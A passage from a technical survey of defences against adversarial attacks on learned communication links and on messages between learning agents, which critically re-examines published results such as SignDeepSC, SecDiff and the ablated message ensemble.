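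The rules may be incomplete or wrong. On the animal images, the validator still helped after the researchers removed every rule about mammals or birds, though less than with the full set. They also damaged the full set by either altering four rules, adding four false ones, or loosening four to allow a wrong alternative, so that the features of a zebra could also indicate a tiger. Loosening rules did the most harm, followed by adding false ones and then altering existing ones. Rejection still improved the results in every case because most of the rules remained correct. An attacker who can edit the rules would probably loosen them, since the validator would then reject no additional honest messages and the operator would have no reason to investigate.

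Melacci and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the classifier and the rules. This attacker adds the validator's weighted penalty to the attack's objective, to find outputs that are both wrong and consistent with the rules. The benefit of rejection shrank considerably but did not disappear at the budgets they tested. On the animal images, the attacker needed larger disturbances to cause the same loss of accuracy in classifiers trained with the rules. With a large enough budget, the attacker always evades the validator. Melacci and colleagues expect that many real attackers will not know the rules, but an attacker can easily guess some rules, such as that a cat is an animal, and find others in public sources, such as the database that supplied the tree in Mahmood and Elhamifar's study.

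### Correcting an output instead of refusing it

Rules can also help the receiver choose a better output, so that the message is not lost. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which a main classifier recognises road signs while additional detectors look for features such as colour, shape and content. Some rules define sufficient features (if a detector reads the word "STOP", the sign is a stop sign), and others define necessary ones (a stop sign has to be an octagon). The system learns a weight for each rule from examples, then chooses the answer that satisfies the rules with the greatest total weight.

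Suppose an attack makes the main classifier classify a stop sign as something else, and this output has weight 2. A detector for the word "STOP" has weight 1.5, and a detector for another feature found only on stop signs has weight 1. If both detectors find their features, "stop sign" scores 2.5 and "not a stop sign" scores 2, so the system corrects the classifier's error. Detecting an octagon would not change this result, because other signs may be octagons too, but failing to detect one would count against "stop sign".

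Gürel and colleagues tested the system on twelve types of German road sign. The budget ε is presumably in steps on the 0–255 scale. The table gives the percentage of signs that each version classified correctly.

| Version | No attack | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 99.4 | 43.1 | 13.5 |
| Ordinary classifier with rules | 98.3 | 71.8 | 48.9 |
| Adversarially trained classifier (ε = 16) | 84.5 | 71.9 | 56.0 |
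| Adversarially trained classifier with rules | 94.7 | 85.6 | 68.0 |

The rules gave the ordinary classifier much of the benefit of adversarial training, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 percentage points instead of 14.8. Combining the rules with adversarial training worked better under attack than either defence alone. It also recovered most of the clean accuracy that adversarial training had lost, because the additional detectors corrected the main classifier's mistakes on unattacked signs.

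But this comparison is too favourable to the rules. The attacker with full knowledge attacked only the main classifier, not the detectors. Gürel and colleagues also transferred attacks from a substitute network that imitated the complete system, but that attacker had no direct access to the detectors either. They also assumed different shares of attacked inputs for different groups of attacks, which a designer would not know in advance. In another set of tests they assumed equal shares throughout, and the rules still improved robustness.

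Their theory explains why attacks on the detectors matter. In a simplified case with n detectors for sufficient features and n for necessary ones, the accuracy is at least

1 − exp(−2n(a − b)²),

where a and b are the detectors' rates of correct and false indications. If a − b = 0.5, the bound is 63 per cent for n = 2 and 99.3 per cent for n = 10. The proof assumes that, for a given type of sign and with or without an attack, the detectors make mistakes independently of each other. An attacker who finds one disturbance that deceives several detectors breaks this assumption. On a communication link, all the detectors would examine the same decoded image, so a single disturbance in the received signal would reach every one of them.

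Experts also have to write rules for the particular application. Road signs are an easy case because governments standardise their shapes and colours. A photograph of an arbitrary scene has far fewer features that must occur together.

### A cross-layer defence for a communication system

In *AI driven semantic protocol attacks on 6G*, Tahenni, Ouameur and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence from a simulated communication system. They combined detection, repair and the cleaning of a shared knowledge graph. Their main tests send speech over a fading channel. The attacker perturbs the source with PGD at ε = 0.05, replaces 15 per cent of the graph's triples and falsifies the rewards from which the network learns to route traffic.

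The defence has four parts:

- An anomaly detector measures how far the signal quality, the distribution of the features and the meaning depart from their usual values.
- An autoencoder, with a limit on how much small input changes can alter its output, reconstructs the signals that the detector flags.
- A graph cleaner removes triples with low confidence or inconsistent timing, and a neural network then looks for unusual patterns among the rest.
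- A limit on rewards reduces the effect of false ones on routing.

The detector raises an alarm when

0.4·d₁ + 0.3·d₂ + 0.3·d₃ > 2.5,

where each d is a deviation in standard deviations. It tests whether a message is unusual, which is not the same as testing a constraint that every correct message satisfies. An attacker who keeps two of the measures normal can move the third by more than six standard deviations without an alarm. Signal quality also presents a practical difficulty. Measures such as the bit error rate and PESQ, a score for speech quality, compare the received signal with the original, which a receiver in service does not normally have. It would need known test signals or an estimate.

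Tahenni and colleagues report that the detector finds 96.2 per cent of attacks and flags 3.8 per cent of clean messages. If 100 of 10,000 messages are attacked, it flags 96 of them and 376 clean ones, so four out of five alarms are false. Rejecting all flagged messages would discard those 376 clean ones. Reconstructing flagged messages does much less harm, since PESQ falls by only 0.05 on a clean message flagged by mistake.

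The researchers also tested the parts separately and in some combinations, with every attack active. PESQ reaches about 4.5 for perfect speech, and Tahenni and colleagues treat 3.0 as the threshold for intelligibility.

| Active parts | Bit error rate | PESQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0038 | 1.3 |
| Detector | 0.0021 | 1.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.00094 | 2.3 |
| Graph cleaner | 0.0031 | 1.4 |
| Reward limit | 0.0028 | 1.5 |
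| Detector and autoencoder | 0.00038 | 2.8 |
| Detector, autoencoder and graph cleaner | 0.00012 | 3.0 |
| All four | 0.000041 | 3.2 |
| No attack and no defence | 0.000039 | 3.9 |

The autoencoder contributes most on its own, but it repairs messages rather than checking them. The detector and the graph cleaner do little by themselves, though the cleaner adds 0.2 to PESQ when the detector and autoencoder are already active. Adversarial training reached a PESQ of 2.1 in the same simulation, better than detection alone, but it cannot correct a poisoned graph. Tahenni and colleagues conclude that all four parts are necessary. The table supports this only for the reward limit, because they did not test the complete system with any one of the other three parts removed.

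In the same study, the complete defence also raised the BLEU-4 score for text under attack from 0.32 to 0.75, compared with 0.82 without an attack. BLEU-4 compares sequences of up to four words. For images under attack, the defence raised a structural similarity score from 0.41 to 0.87, compared with 0.94 without an attack.

The reported error rates do not fit the description of the system. Tahenni and colleagues say that messages without an alarm go straight to the decoder, so the 3.8 per cent of attacked messages that the detector misses should not be reconstructed. If their bit error rate were 0.0038, the rate without the defence, they alone would raise the average to 0.00014, more than three times the reported 0.000041. Elsewhere, Tahenni and colleagues write that the autoencoder reconstructs even undetected attacks, which would explain the low error rate but contradicts their first description.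 Alternatively, the detector may miss only the weakest attacks.

In a further test, the attacker knew the detector's threshold and the minimum confidence of 0.85 that the graph cleaner requires.

| Attack | Detection rate | Bit error rate | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, threshold unknown | 96.2% | 0.000041 | 3.2 |
| PGD, threshold known | 81.4% | 0.00021 | 2.9 |
| False triples, minimum confidence unknown | 94.3% | 0.000041 | 3.2 |
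| False triples, minimum confidence known | 79.3% | 0.000087 | 2.8 |

The 81.4 per cent detection rate is surprisingly high. The attacker was supposed to search only among disturbances that keep the detector's score at or below 2.2, and the alarm threshold is 2.5, so the detector should have flagged almost none of the results. The search therefore probably failed to meet the limit in most cases, and a better search could evade the detector much more often.

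For the graph, the attacker gave each false triple a confidence of 0.87, enough to pass the minimum. The neural network in the cleaner still found 79.3 per cent of them, but the attacker made no evident attempt to deceive that network. If 15 per cent of the graph's 48,200 triples were false, about 1,500 of those 7,230 would remain after cleaning. If the attacker did not know the minimum, the reported detection rate of 94.3 per cent would leave about 410. This figure is less certain because Tahenni and colleagues also describe the 94.3 per cent as an F1 score, which also counts true triples that the cleaner removes by mistake.

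## Repairing received messages with a protected summary or a generative model

A fixed constraint can show that a message is wrong, but it rarely contains enough information to recover the correct one. The receiver has a better chance of recovering it if the sender also transmits a short summary over a better-protected channel, or if the receiver has a generative model, a network that has learned what plausible messages look like.

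### A summary on a separate channel

Alhaj, Tajeddine and Sarieddeen (2026), in *SignDeepSC*, protect DeepSC with a summary that they call a semantic signature. Their attacker sits between the sender and the receiver and adds a disturbance to the transmitted signal. The defence works in four steps:

1. The signature generator condenses the 30 × 128 numbers that the semantic encoder produces for a sentence into 128 numbers. It uses attention, in which a network computes how much weight to give each position.
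2. A scrambler changes the order of the 30 positions before transmission. The order depends on 16 bits, each of which records whether one number in the signature is larger than the number four places before it. Moderate noise rarely reverses these comparisons, so the receiver can work out the same order from the signature and undo it.
3. A separate encoder compresses the signature to 16 numbers for a side channel, such as another frequency band. The main signal has 480.
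4. The receiver splits the signature into eight parts. Each layer of the decoder uses attention to draw a correction A from these parts, and mixes it with its own features X before it takes in the main signal.

Apart from a final rescaling, the mixing rule is

X′ = (1 − g)·X + g·A,

where the network computes a value of g between 0 and 1 for each number. The initial setting puts g near 0.88, so the decoder starts out relying mostly on the signature. During training, Alhaj and colleagues also replace the main features with random noise, with a probability that falls from 0.7 to 0.1. The decoder therefore has to learn to rebuild sentences from the signature alone. DeepSC's original sender keeps its weights, and the training includes no adversarial disturbances.

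The table gives results on a channel without fading, at 12 dB and ε = 0.7. The similarity score comes from a language model that compares the meanings of the sent and recovered sentences. SemRECT is an older repair method, described below.

| Link | BLEU-4, no attack | BLEU-4, FGSM | BLEU-4, PGD | Similarity, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSC, undefended | 0.739 | 0.070 | 0.033 | 0.510 |
| DeepSC, adversarially trained | 0.659 | 0.184 | 0.093 | 0.614 |
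| SemRECT | 0.764 | 0.200 | 0.145 | 0.532 |
| SignDeepSC | 0.833 | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.659 |

SignDeepSC has the best score in every column and is the only defence that clearly improves the link when there is no attack. Under PGD, its BLEU score is three times that of the adversarially trained link, but still two thirds lower than its clean score. The two links' similarity scores are much closer, at 0.659 and 0.614. Even a broken version of SignDeepSC with a BLEU score of zero had a similarity of about 0.41, so the useful part of the similarity scale starts well above zero.

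### An unequal comparison

The adversarially trained link was trained on disturbances of only ε = 0.1. Alhaj and colleagues tested at 0.7 to see how the defences cope with attacks outside their training. If each transmitted number has unit power, a disturbance of 0.1 has 1 per cent of the signal's power and one of 0.7 has 49 per cent. A link trained at 0.7 might have scored higher under attack, though it would probably have lost more performance when not under attack, so the table does not show which method is better for a designer who expects strong attacks.

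The attacker of the adversarially trained link also knew more than the attacker of SignDeepSC. It had the weights of the whole system, whereas SignDeepSC's attacker lacked the signature generator, the side channel's networks and the scrambler, and so could not compute gradients through them. Alhaj and colleagues justify this by arguing that these parts depend on content the attacker cannot intercept. But the weights are the same for every message, and isolating the side channel does not keep them secret. An attack fitted to one message already requires knowing the sentence, so an attacker who also has the weights can compute the signature without intercepting it.

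Alhaj and colleagues also tested a joint attack that disturbs both channels. They kept the disturbance of the main signal at 0.7 and used a fading channel.

| Disturbance of the signature | BLEU-4, FGSM | BLEU-4, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.244 | 0.238 |
| 0.1 | 0.259 | 0.050 |
| 0.3 | 0.244 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.226 | 0.046 |
| 0.7 | 0.228 | 0.042 |

A small PGD disturbance of the signature removes almost all of the protection. On the same fading channel, the adversarially trained link scored 0.084 under PGD, so the ranking of the two defences reverses. FGSM does little harm even at 0.7, but PGD succeeds at 0.1, so the FGSM result shows only that a single step fails to find the harmful direction.

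The collapse is due to the direction of the disturbance rather than its size, and possibly also to the attacker's better gradients. At 0.1, the disturbance has about the same power as the ordinary noise on the side channel, which has an SNR of 20 dB. In a separate test without an attacker, the link still worked well when the side channel had ten times as much random noise. The joint attack has white-box access to both channels, while the 0.238 in the first row matches the main experiment, where the attacker had no such access. Alhaj and colleagues do not report results for an attacker who can compute every gradient but can disturb only the main signal. Those results would show how much protection the signature gives when its channel is secure.

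### Masked gradients

Another experiment removed parts of the trained system, under the same fading, SNR and budget.

| Version | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the scrambler | 0.795 | 0.250 | 0.226 |
| Complete | 0.778 | 0.375 | 0.537 |

The complete system scores far higher under PGD than under FGSM, although PGD should be the stronger attack. It also scores more than twice the 0.237 it achieved in the main experiment, and Alhaj and colleagues give no reason for the difference.

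Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list this reversal as a warning sign of masked gradients. Gradients are masked when damaging disturbances exist but following the gradients does not lead an attacker to them. This can happen because a step has no usable derivative, because the defence is random, or because the gradient vanishes or explodes over many layers. Other warning signs are that black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random search finds errors the gradient attack missed, or allowing larger disturbances does not help the attacker. Athalye and colleagues examined nine image defences and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those seven completely and one partly.

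The PGD attack on SignDeepSC also cannot always reach the edge of its budget. It starts from a random point within the budget and takes ten steps of 0.07, so a coordinate that starts at −0.5 can get no further than +0.2, even if the best value is +0.7. If the gradients never changed sign, the coordinates would on average end up at 75 per cent of the limit, which FGSM reaches in one step. PGD still did more damage than FGSM to the undefended and adversarially trained links, and to SignDeepSC without its scrambler. It did less damage than FGSM only when the scrambler was present.

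The attacker's lack of access to the scrambler would explain the reversal. Without the right order of positions, the attacker optimises the disturbance for the wrong decoder. Ten steps may fit the disturbance more closely to that decoder than one step does, so less of the damage carries over to the real one. Alhaj and colleagues warn that the scrambler is a heuristic, offers no cryptographic guarantee and may raise concerns about gradient masking.

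A better-informed attacker could get around the scrambler. The order depends only on the signature, so disturbing the main signal does not change it. An attacker who knows the signature's 16 bits can therefore compute exact gradients through the reordering. One who does not can average the gradients over a sample of the 65,536 possible orders, as Athalye and colleagues did against randomised defences. The 0.226 measured without the scrambler is thus a better estimate of the protection the signature provides than the 0.537 measured with it, and even 0.226 may be too high.

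Removing the signature from the trained system reduced the BLEU score to 0.004 without any attack. The decoder had learned to depend on the signature and also needs it to restore the order of the positions. A jammer who blocks the signature's 16 numbers can therefore disable the whole link. A version trained to work without the signature might perform better, but the experiment did not include one.

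### Generated representations in SemRECT

*SemProtector* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2023) uses a different kind of summary. Its repair module, SemRECT, has a generator G trained to turn a vector of 100 random numbers into a realistic latent representation. For each message, the sender searches for a vector z such that G(z) can stand in for the real representation, and sends z as the summary. The receiver computes G(z) with its own copy of G, and another network, the calibrator, uses the result to correct the received features.

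Liu and colleagues attacked the link with FGSM, using gradients from a substitute model. With their defences in place, the attack succeeded against only 6 per cent of the text messages. When there was no attack, adding SemRECT to an image link lowered the peak signal-to-noise ratio on CIFAR-10 from 25.5 to 23.2 dB.

This attack is a weak test of the repair because it takes only one step and has no access to the calibrator. In a comparison by Alhaj and colleagues that used PGD, SemRECT's BLEU score fell from 0.764 to 0.145. However, they had to build their own version of SemRECT and guess the form of the calibrator, which Liu and colleagues had not specified, so the low score may partly reflect that guess.

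SemRECT adapts an image defence, *Defense-GAN* (2018), which replaces each incoming image with a similar one that its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found disturbed images of digits that the generator could already produce, so a perfect replacement would leave them unchanged. In practice the replacement is imperfect, and it disrupted some of these images. A second attack, which computed its gradients as if the replacement step did nothing, succeeded 45 per cent of the time.

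These attacks do not transfer directly to SemRECT, because its sender computes z from the clean representation and a disturbance on the channel cannot change z. But an attacker could compute gradients more easily than for *Defense-GAN* by treating G(z) as a constant and differentiating through the calibrator and the decoder, without going through the search for z. Liu and colleagues did not try this attack.

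### Diffusion models at the receiver

To train a diffusion model, the designer adds random noise to images and the network learns to predict it. The trained model can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a plausible image remains. *SecDiff* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to repair images received over a learned link. At each of 50 steps, the receiver simulates transmitting its current estimate, compares the decoded result with what it decoded from the real signal, and adjusts the estimate to reduce the difference.

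In the first attack, a jammer sends Gaussian noise on a fifth of the subcarriers, the narrow frequency bands into which OFDM divides a signal. The receiver compares the power of the data with the power of the known pilots on each subcarrier. It flags any subcarrier where the difference is more than two standard deviations from the average, and the diffusion model fills in what is missing. With the total jamming power 8 dB above the signal, SecDiff raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio from 25.1 to 26.8 dB and reduced the Fréchet inception distance from 155 to 42. The Fréchet inception distance measures the statistical difference between a set of reconstructed images and a set of real ones. It does not compare each image with its own original, so a convincing picture of the wrong face could still improve the score.

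The rule for detecting jammed subcarriers has a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Suppose that a share ρ of the subcarriers has extra power D and the rest have none. The average is ρD and the standard deviation is D√(ρ(1 − ρ)), so each jammed subcarrier lies

√((1 − ρ)/ρ)

standard deviations above the average, however large D is. At ρ = 0.2 this is exactly 2, the threshold for an alarm. At ρ = 0.3 it is only 1.5, and a jammer of any strength would escape detection except through random fluctuations. Zhao and colleagues did test ρ = 0.3, and the image quality barely changed. The diffusion model therefore probably does most of the repair, with little help from the detector. In line with this, removing the detector's influence on the repair cost only 0.4 dB.

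In the second attack, the attacker sends false pilots that make the receiver estimate the radio path incorrectly. SecDiff alternates between estimating the image and correcting its estimate of the path. Zhao and colleagues count a recovery as successful if the peak signal-to-noise ratio exceeds 20 dB.

| Receiver | Successful recoveries | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Learned link without repair | 0% | 10.6 dB (all images) |
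| DiffCom-b, an earlier diffusion method | 37% | 22.9 dB (successful recoveries only) |
| SecDiff | 74% | 27.3 dB (successful recoveries only) |

The averages leave out the failures, which are a quarter of SecDiff's images and almost two thirds of DiffCom-b's. If the failures were as bad as unrepaired images, the averages over all images would be about 23 dB for SecDiff and 15 dB for DiffCom-b. SecDiff's lead would grow, but its average would be much lower. All the test images are faces, and the diffusion model was trained on the same collection, so the results may not carry over to more varied images.

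### Attacks computed through the repair

In tests, SecDiff helped against two attacks, jamming and false pilots. Neither attack uses the gradient of any network, so SecDiff remains untested against disturbances crafted from gradients, whether computed on the original link or through the diffusion steps.

*Towards Secure Semantic Transmission In the Era of GenAI* reports on a crafted disturbance with a tenth of the signal's power. This 2025 case study found that a diffusion model greatly reduced the error at the receiver, and helped more as the SNR fell. Since the attack's power relative to the signal stayed the same, part of that benefit probably came from removing ordinary noise. Fallahreyhani and colleagues also use a diffusion model in their image link, and report gains of up to 9.5 dB under PGD attacks on the source and up to 10.8 dB under crafted radio signals with fading. Their link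 sends two versions of each image, and the receiver adjusts the strength of the repair based on the disagreement between them and other signs. If an attacker disturbs both versions consistently, the receiver might therefore repair the image only lightly.

Research on image classifiers provides more evidence on attacks through a generative repair step, and it is mostly discouraging. The PixelDefend defence uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one nearby. Its designers claimed 46 per cent accuracy under attack and considered it impractical to attack through the whole system. Athalye and colleagues replaced the repair step with a simple approximation when they computed gradients, and accuracy fell to 9 per cent.

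Diffusion models are harder to test because they are random and involve many steps. According to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), several studies found that a standard set of attacks overestimates their robustness, because masked gradients keep the attacks from finding the real weaknesses. Newer tests average over the model's randomness and follow the gradient through every step, recomputing intermediate results so that the calculation fits in memory. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a thorough evaluation that found smaller gains from diffusion than earlier reports had claimed. In *Keep It Real* (2025), 100 steps of PGD with gradients through the entire defence reduced the estimated worst-case accuracy to 14.1 per cent on 64 images that the system had initially classified correctly. Some of these failures may not be due to the attack, because the model's randomness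 can also cause errors on images that the system usually classifies correctly.

An attacker can also avoid triggering the repair by sending a plausible message. *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication* (Xi and Zhu, 2025) describes an attacker who intercepts the latent representation of an image and replaces it with one for a different image, such as a tiger instead of a cat. The attacker either edits the representation with a diffusion model and a text prompt, or adjusts it step by step using the gradient of a loss that measures closeness to the desired meaning. The false representations keep the statistics of real ones, so they contain no statistical anomaly for a generative model to correct. Xi and Zhu conclude that such links need mechanisms to verify the integrity and origin of the data they carry.

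### What authentication of the summary would secure

Alhaj and colleagues suggest that frequency hopping or encryption could protect the signature's channel. Hopping makes the signal harder to target, but neither measure proves that the content is unchanged. With some ciphers, an attacker who flips a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted one. A message authentication code lets the receiver detect such changes. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short tag from the message, and the receiver, who has the same key, recomputes the tag and checks that the two match. An attacker without the key has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of guessing a 128-bit tag.

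As with the latent representation, a tag works only if the designer first converts the signature to coded bits. The receiver would then get either the exact signature or none, so the small disturbance that defeated SignDeepSC would no longer work. The tag should also cover a message counter, or an attacker could record a valid signature and resend it with a different message. At 8 bits per number, the 16 numbers and the tag take 256 bits. Thirty words from a vocabulary of 20,000 take about 430 bits without compression, so for short texts it may be simpler to authenticate the sentence itself.

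Authenticating the signature does not protect the main signal. An attacker who knows the sentence and the generator's weights can still compute the signature and design a disturbance of the main signal that takes it into account. Authentication also does not help if the attacker alters the message before the sender computes the signature. An attacker can still block the signature, which SignDeepSC needs for every sentence.

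The receiver could use an authentic signature to check its output, by computing the signature of the decoded sentence and comparing the two. SignDeepSC does not do this, and mixes the signature with the main features even when they conflict. The check would catch the error in Xi and Zhu's example, where a cat becomes a tiger, provided the two signatures differ enough. But training does not guarantee that different meanings have clearly different signatures. "The train at five" and "the train at nine" might differ by less than the tolerance the check needs for ordinary errors, and an attacker with the model's weights could search for such pairs. A cryptographic hash of the exact sentence would tell them apart, but it would also reject sentences with harmless mistakes. If each word independently has a 99 per cent chance of being decoded correctly, the receiver would reject 26 per cent of genuine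 30-word sentences.

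## Checking messages between learning agents

When agents learn to send each other messages, the receiver has no grammar, timetable or original sentence to check them against. It has to use weaker evidence, such as what honest messages normally look like or whether different senders' messages lead to the same decision.

### How agents develop a private code

In cooperative reinforcement learning, each agent sees only part of its surroundings, so it can benefit from the vectors that other agents send. The numbers in these vectors get their meanings from training, not from a designer. For example, a number comes to represent the distance to an enemy if the team earns more reward when sender and receiver treat it that way. Another training run may produce a completely different code, so a validator has no fixed list of meanings to check messages against.

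One compromised sender can mislead the whole team. In CommNet, an early design, each agent receives the average of the messages that all agents sent in the previous step. If one of three agents changes a number in its message by 3, the average changes by 1 for everyone. If the numbers have no limit, the sender can move the average to any value. Each receiver uses the average to estimate the Q-value of every available action, meaning the future reward it expects from that action, and takes the action with the highest Q-value. If the best two actions have similar Q-values, a small shift in the average can make the receiver choose the wrong one.

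### A filter trained against a learned attacker

Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, trained both an attacker that alters messages and a filter for the altered messages. The attacker is a network inside one agent. Its inputs are what that agent has observed, received and intended to send, and its output is a change to the outgoing message. Reinforcement learning trains it to lower the team's reward, with a small penalty for large changes. The agent otherwise acts normally, so its behaviour does not reveal the attack.

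The filter processes messages in two stages before the system combines them. An anomaly detector gives each message a probability of being hostile, and a random draw with that probability decides whether the message goes to the second stage. There, a reconstructor replaces it with an estimate of the original. During training, the detector learns from the team's reward and from labels that identify the hostile messages. The reconstructor learns to minimise the squared distance between its output and the original. Its training also includes honest messages, which it should return unchanged, so that a false alarm does little harm.

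The reconstructor receives only the altered message, so it can recover the original only if the altered message still contains some information about it. The attacks preserve some of this information because they add a disturbance to the original or blend the two. If a hostile agent sent the same vector whatever it had observed, no reconstructor could recover the correct message.

Xue and colleagues tested three communication designs, each on a different task. Three predators using CommNet hunt six prey on a small grid, and it takes two predators to catch one prey. In one version, failed attempts reduce the reward. Cars using TarMAC, which weights messages by their relevance, must cross road junctions without colliding. Units using NDQ, which keeps messages short, fight battles in the game StarCraft II. In one of these battles, only a scout knows where the enemy is.

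| Design and task | No attack | Attack | Attack with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet, no cost for failed attempts | Full reward | 40% less reward | Close to full reward |
| CommNet, failed attempts cost reward | Full reward | 33% less reward | Close to full reward |
| TarMAC, easy junction | 99.9% success | 87.2% | 96.4% |
| TarMAC, hard junctions | 94.9% success | 88.8% | 93.2% |
| NDQ, two battles | Not given as a number | Sharp drop in wins | About 60% and 55% wins |

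The result for the hard junctions is uncertain because the attacked and filtered scores differ by only 4.5 points, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals extend 7 to 8 points either side.

The filter became much less effective when the attacker adapted. Xue and colleagues froze the trained filter and retrained the attacker, and CommNet's reward fell by about 30 and 20 per cent in the two hunting tasks, bringing back most of the original damage. The win rate in StarCraft II also dropped significantly. The filter had learned to recognise one attacker's messages, and a new attacker could learn to send different ones.

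The researchers treat attack and defence as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They keep a collection of attackers and a collection of filters, test every pairing, and record the team's reward. From these results they calculate a mixture for each side, which is a set of probabilities for choosing from its collection, such that neither side could do better by changing only its own probabilities. They then train a new attacker against the mixture of filters and a new filter against the mixture of attackers, add both to the collections, and repeat. The finished defence picks among its filters at random, using the calculated probabilities.

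This modestly raised the expected reward in all six tasks, by 2 to 11 per cent over a single filter. Xue and colleagues do not report how the finished mixture performs against a new attacker trained to defeat it.

They also tested two hostile agents in teams of four. The filter still restored cooperation, though it needed much more training. They assumed that hostile agents never communicate or cooperate with each other, and chose the hostile agents at random. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) criticises earlier attacks for choosing messages arbitrarily, and develops attacks that select which messages to alter and when. Random choice may therefore understate the damage a more selective attacker could do.

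### Acting on random subsets of messages

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, propose Ablated Message Ensemble, a defence that works without recognising hostile messages, provided most messages are unaltered. Each of the N agents receives N − 1 messages, and the attacker may change up to C of them in any way, where C is less than half of N − 1.

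During training, which involves no attacks, each agent uses only a random subset of k messages to choose its action. After training, the agent runs the same network on every subset of size k and gets one suggested action from each. It then takes the most common suggestion if the actions are discrete, such as "left" or "right", or the median of each coordinate if they are continuous, such as an acceleration.

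The median is safe from extreme values if more than half of the subsets contain no hostile message. Writing B(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the condition is

B(N − 1 − C, k) > ½ · B(N − 1, k).

Each coordinate of the action then lies between the lowest and highest values that honest subsets produce. A hostile subset can produce an enormous acceleration, but that acceleration counts as only one value in the ranking.

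For a vote, the winning action needs more votes than there are subsets containing a hostile message:

winning votes > B(N − 1, k) − B(N − 1 − C, k).

At least one honest subset must then have voted for it. An agent can check this condition at every step if it has an upper bound on C.

With nine incoming messages, of which two are hostile (N = 10, C = 2), the numbers are as follows.

| Subset size k | All subsets | Wholly honest subsets | Honest share | Votes needed for the guarantee |
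|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 78% | 3 |
| 2 | 36 | 21 | 58% | 16 |
| 3 | 84 | 35 | 42% | 50 |

At k = 3, honest subsets are no longer a majority, so the guarantee for the median fails. The guarantee for a vote needs 50 votes, but only 35 subsets are honest, so the attacker can always prevent it by voting for something else. The largest usable k is therefore 2, the value Sun and colleagues use in their experiments.

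### What the agent gives up

An agent with k = 2 bases each suggestion on two messages instead of nine, although some decisions depend on combining more than two. Sun and colleagues found that a larger k raised the reward when there was no attack but reduced the protection against attacks.

Voting can also suppress a fact that only one sender knows. Suppose one of nine senders has seen a pedestrian. Its message appears in 8 of the 36 pairs. If those 8 pairs vote to brake and the other 28 vote to drive on, the agent drives on. The agent cannot tell from the votes whether a lone warning is honest or hostile, so it overrules the warning in either case. The method works best when the honest messages overlap, as Sun and colleagues assume they usually do.

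Agents could use a larger k if they first detected and removed some hostile messages. Sun and colleagues give the example of 29 messages with three hostile ones, where k can be at most 5. If the agent removes one hostile message, k can rise to 8. But if it removes an honest message instead, three of the remaining 28 are hostile, and at k = 8 only 35 per cent of the subsets are honest, so the guarantee no longer holds.

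### What the guarantee does not promise

An action can satisfy the vote condition and still be a poor choice. Suppose the 21 honest pairs in the example cast 12 votes for action A, 8 for B and 1 for C. If the 15 pairs with a hostile message all vote for C, it wins with 16 votes. The guarantee holds because one honest pair suggested C, but the attacker has turned the least popular honest suggestion into the decision.

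The median has a similar weakness. Suppose a car has to go round an obstacle, and 11 honest pairs suggest steering left (−1) while 10 suggest steering right (+1). If the 15 other pairs suggest 0, the median is 0 and the car drives straight into the obstacle. This action lies within the guaranteed range, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some actions in the range may be unsafe.

The guarantee about the total reward is therefore weaker than it may sound. For discrete actions, if the conditions hold at every step, the reward is at least as high as the lowest the agent could get without an attack if it always acted on the worst possible subset of messages. Sun and colleagues suggest estimating this minimum from training runs, but a random run is very unlikely to reach it. If one pair in 36 leads to a harmful action at each step, the chance of randomly choosing that pair ten times in a row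 is less than one in 10¹⁵, though an attacker might make it happen every time.

For continuous actions, the guarantee allows the expected reward to fall by as much as

(ε_R + γ · V_max · ε_P) / (1 − γ).

Here ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the honest range, and ε_P is the largest difference in the probabilities of what happens next. V_max is the largest possible total reward, and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. If each step earns between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, V_max is 100. If ε_R and ε_P are both 0.01, the permitted loss is (0.01 + 0.99)/0.01 = 100, which equals V_max, so the guarantee does not rule out losing the entire reward.

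In the proof, a message also counts as honest if nobody altered it, even when its sender has been misled. When agents pass on what they have heard, one hostile message at an early step can distort several later messages that the condition does not count as hostile.

The measured results are much better than the worst case. Sun and colleagues tested two tasks, one in which nine agents collected food and one in which ten agents managed stocks of goods, both with k = 2. They trained attackers by reinforcement learning to minimise one victim's reward. Undefended agents lost much of their reward and sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages. Adversarial training did not help, probably because the attacker could make large changes to several messages and the agent did not know which ones had been changed. With the ensemble, reward under one or two hostile messages was close to that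 without an attack. With three hostile messages, the guarantee no longer applies, but the ensemble still did better than the alternatives.

The food and stock agents sent messages in a fixed format, such as the position of a piece of food. In a third task, nine agents each looked at small patches of a handwritten digit, exchanged learned messages, each a vector of 32 numbers, and classified the digit together. The ensemble considerably improved their accuracy under trained attackers, which suggests that the method does not depend on readable messages.

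### Consensus checks between vehicles

Vehicles can share what they perceive by exchanging feature maps, grids of numbers that a network computes from laser scans. The receiving vehicle, called the ego vehicle, combines these maps with its own to detect the objects around it. Designers normally train such networks on labelled scenes instead of rewards, but the messages are just as unreadable. Unlike the agents in the earlier examples, the ego vehicle can compare the result with what it sees itself.

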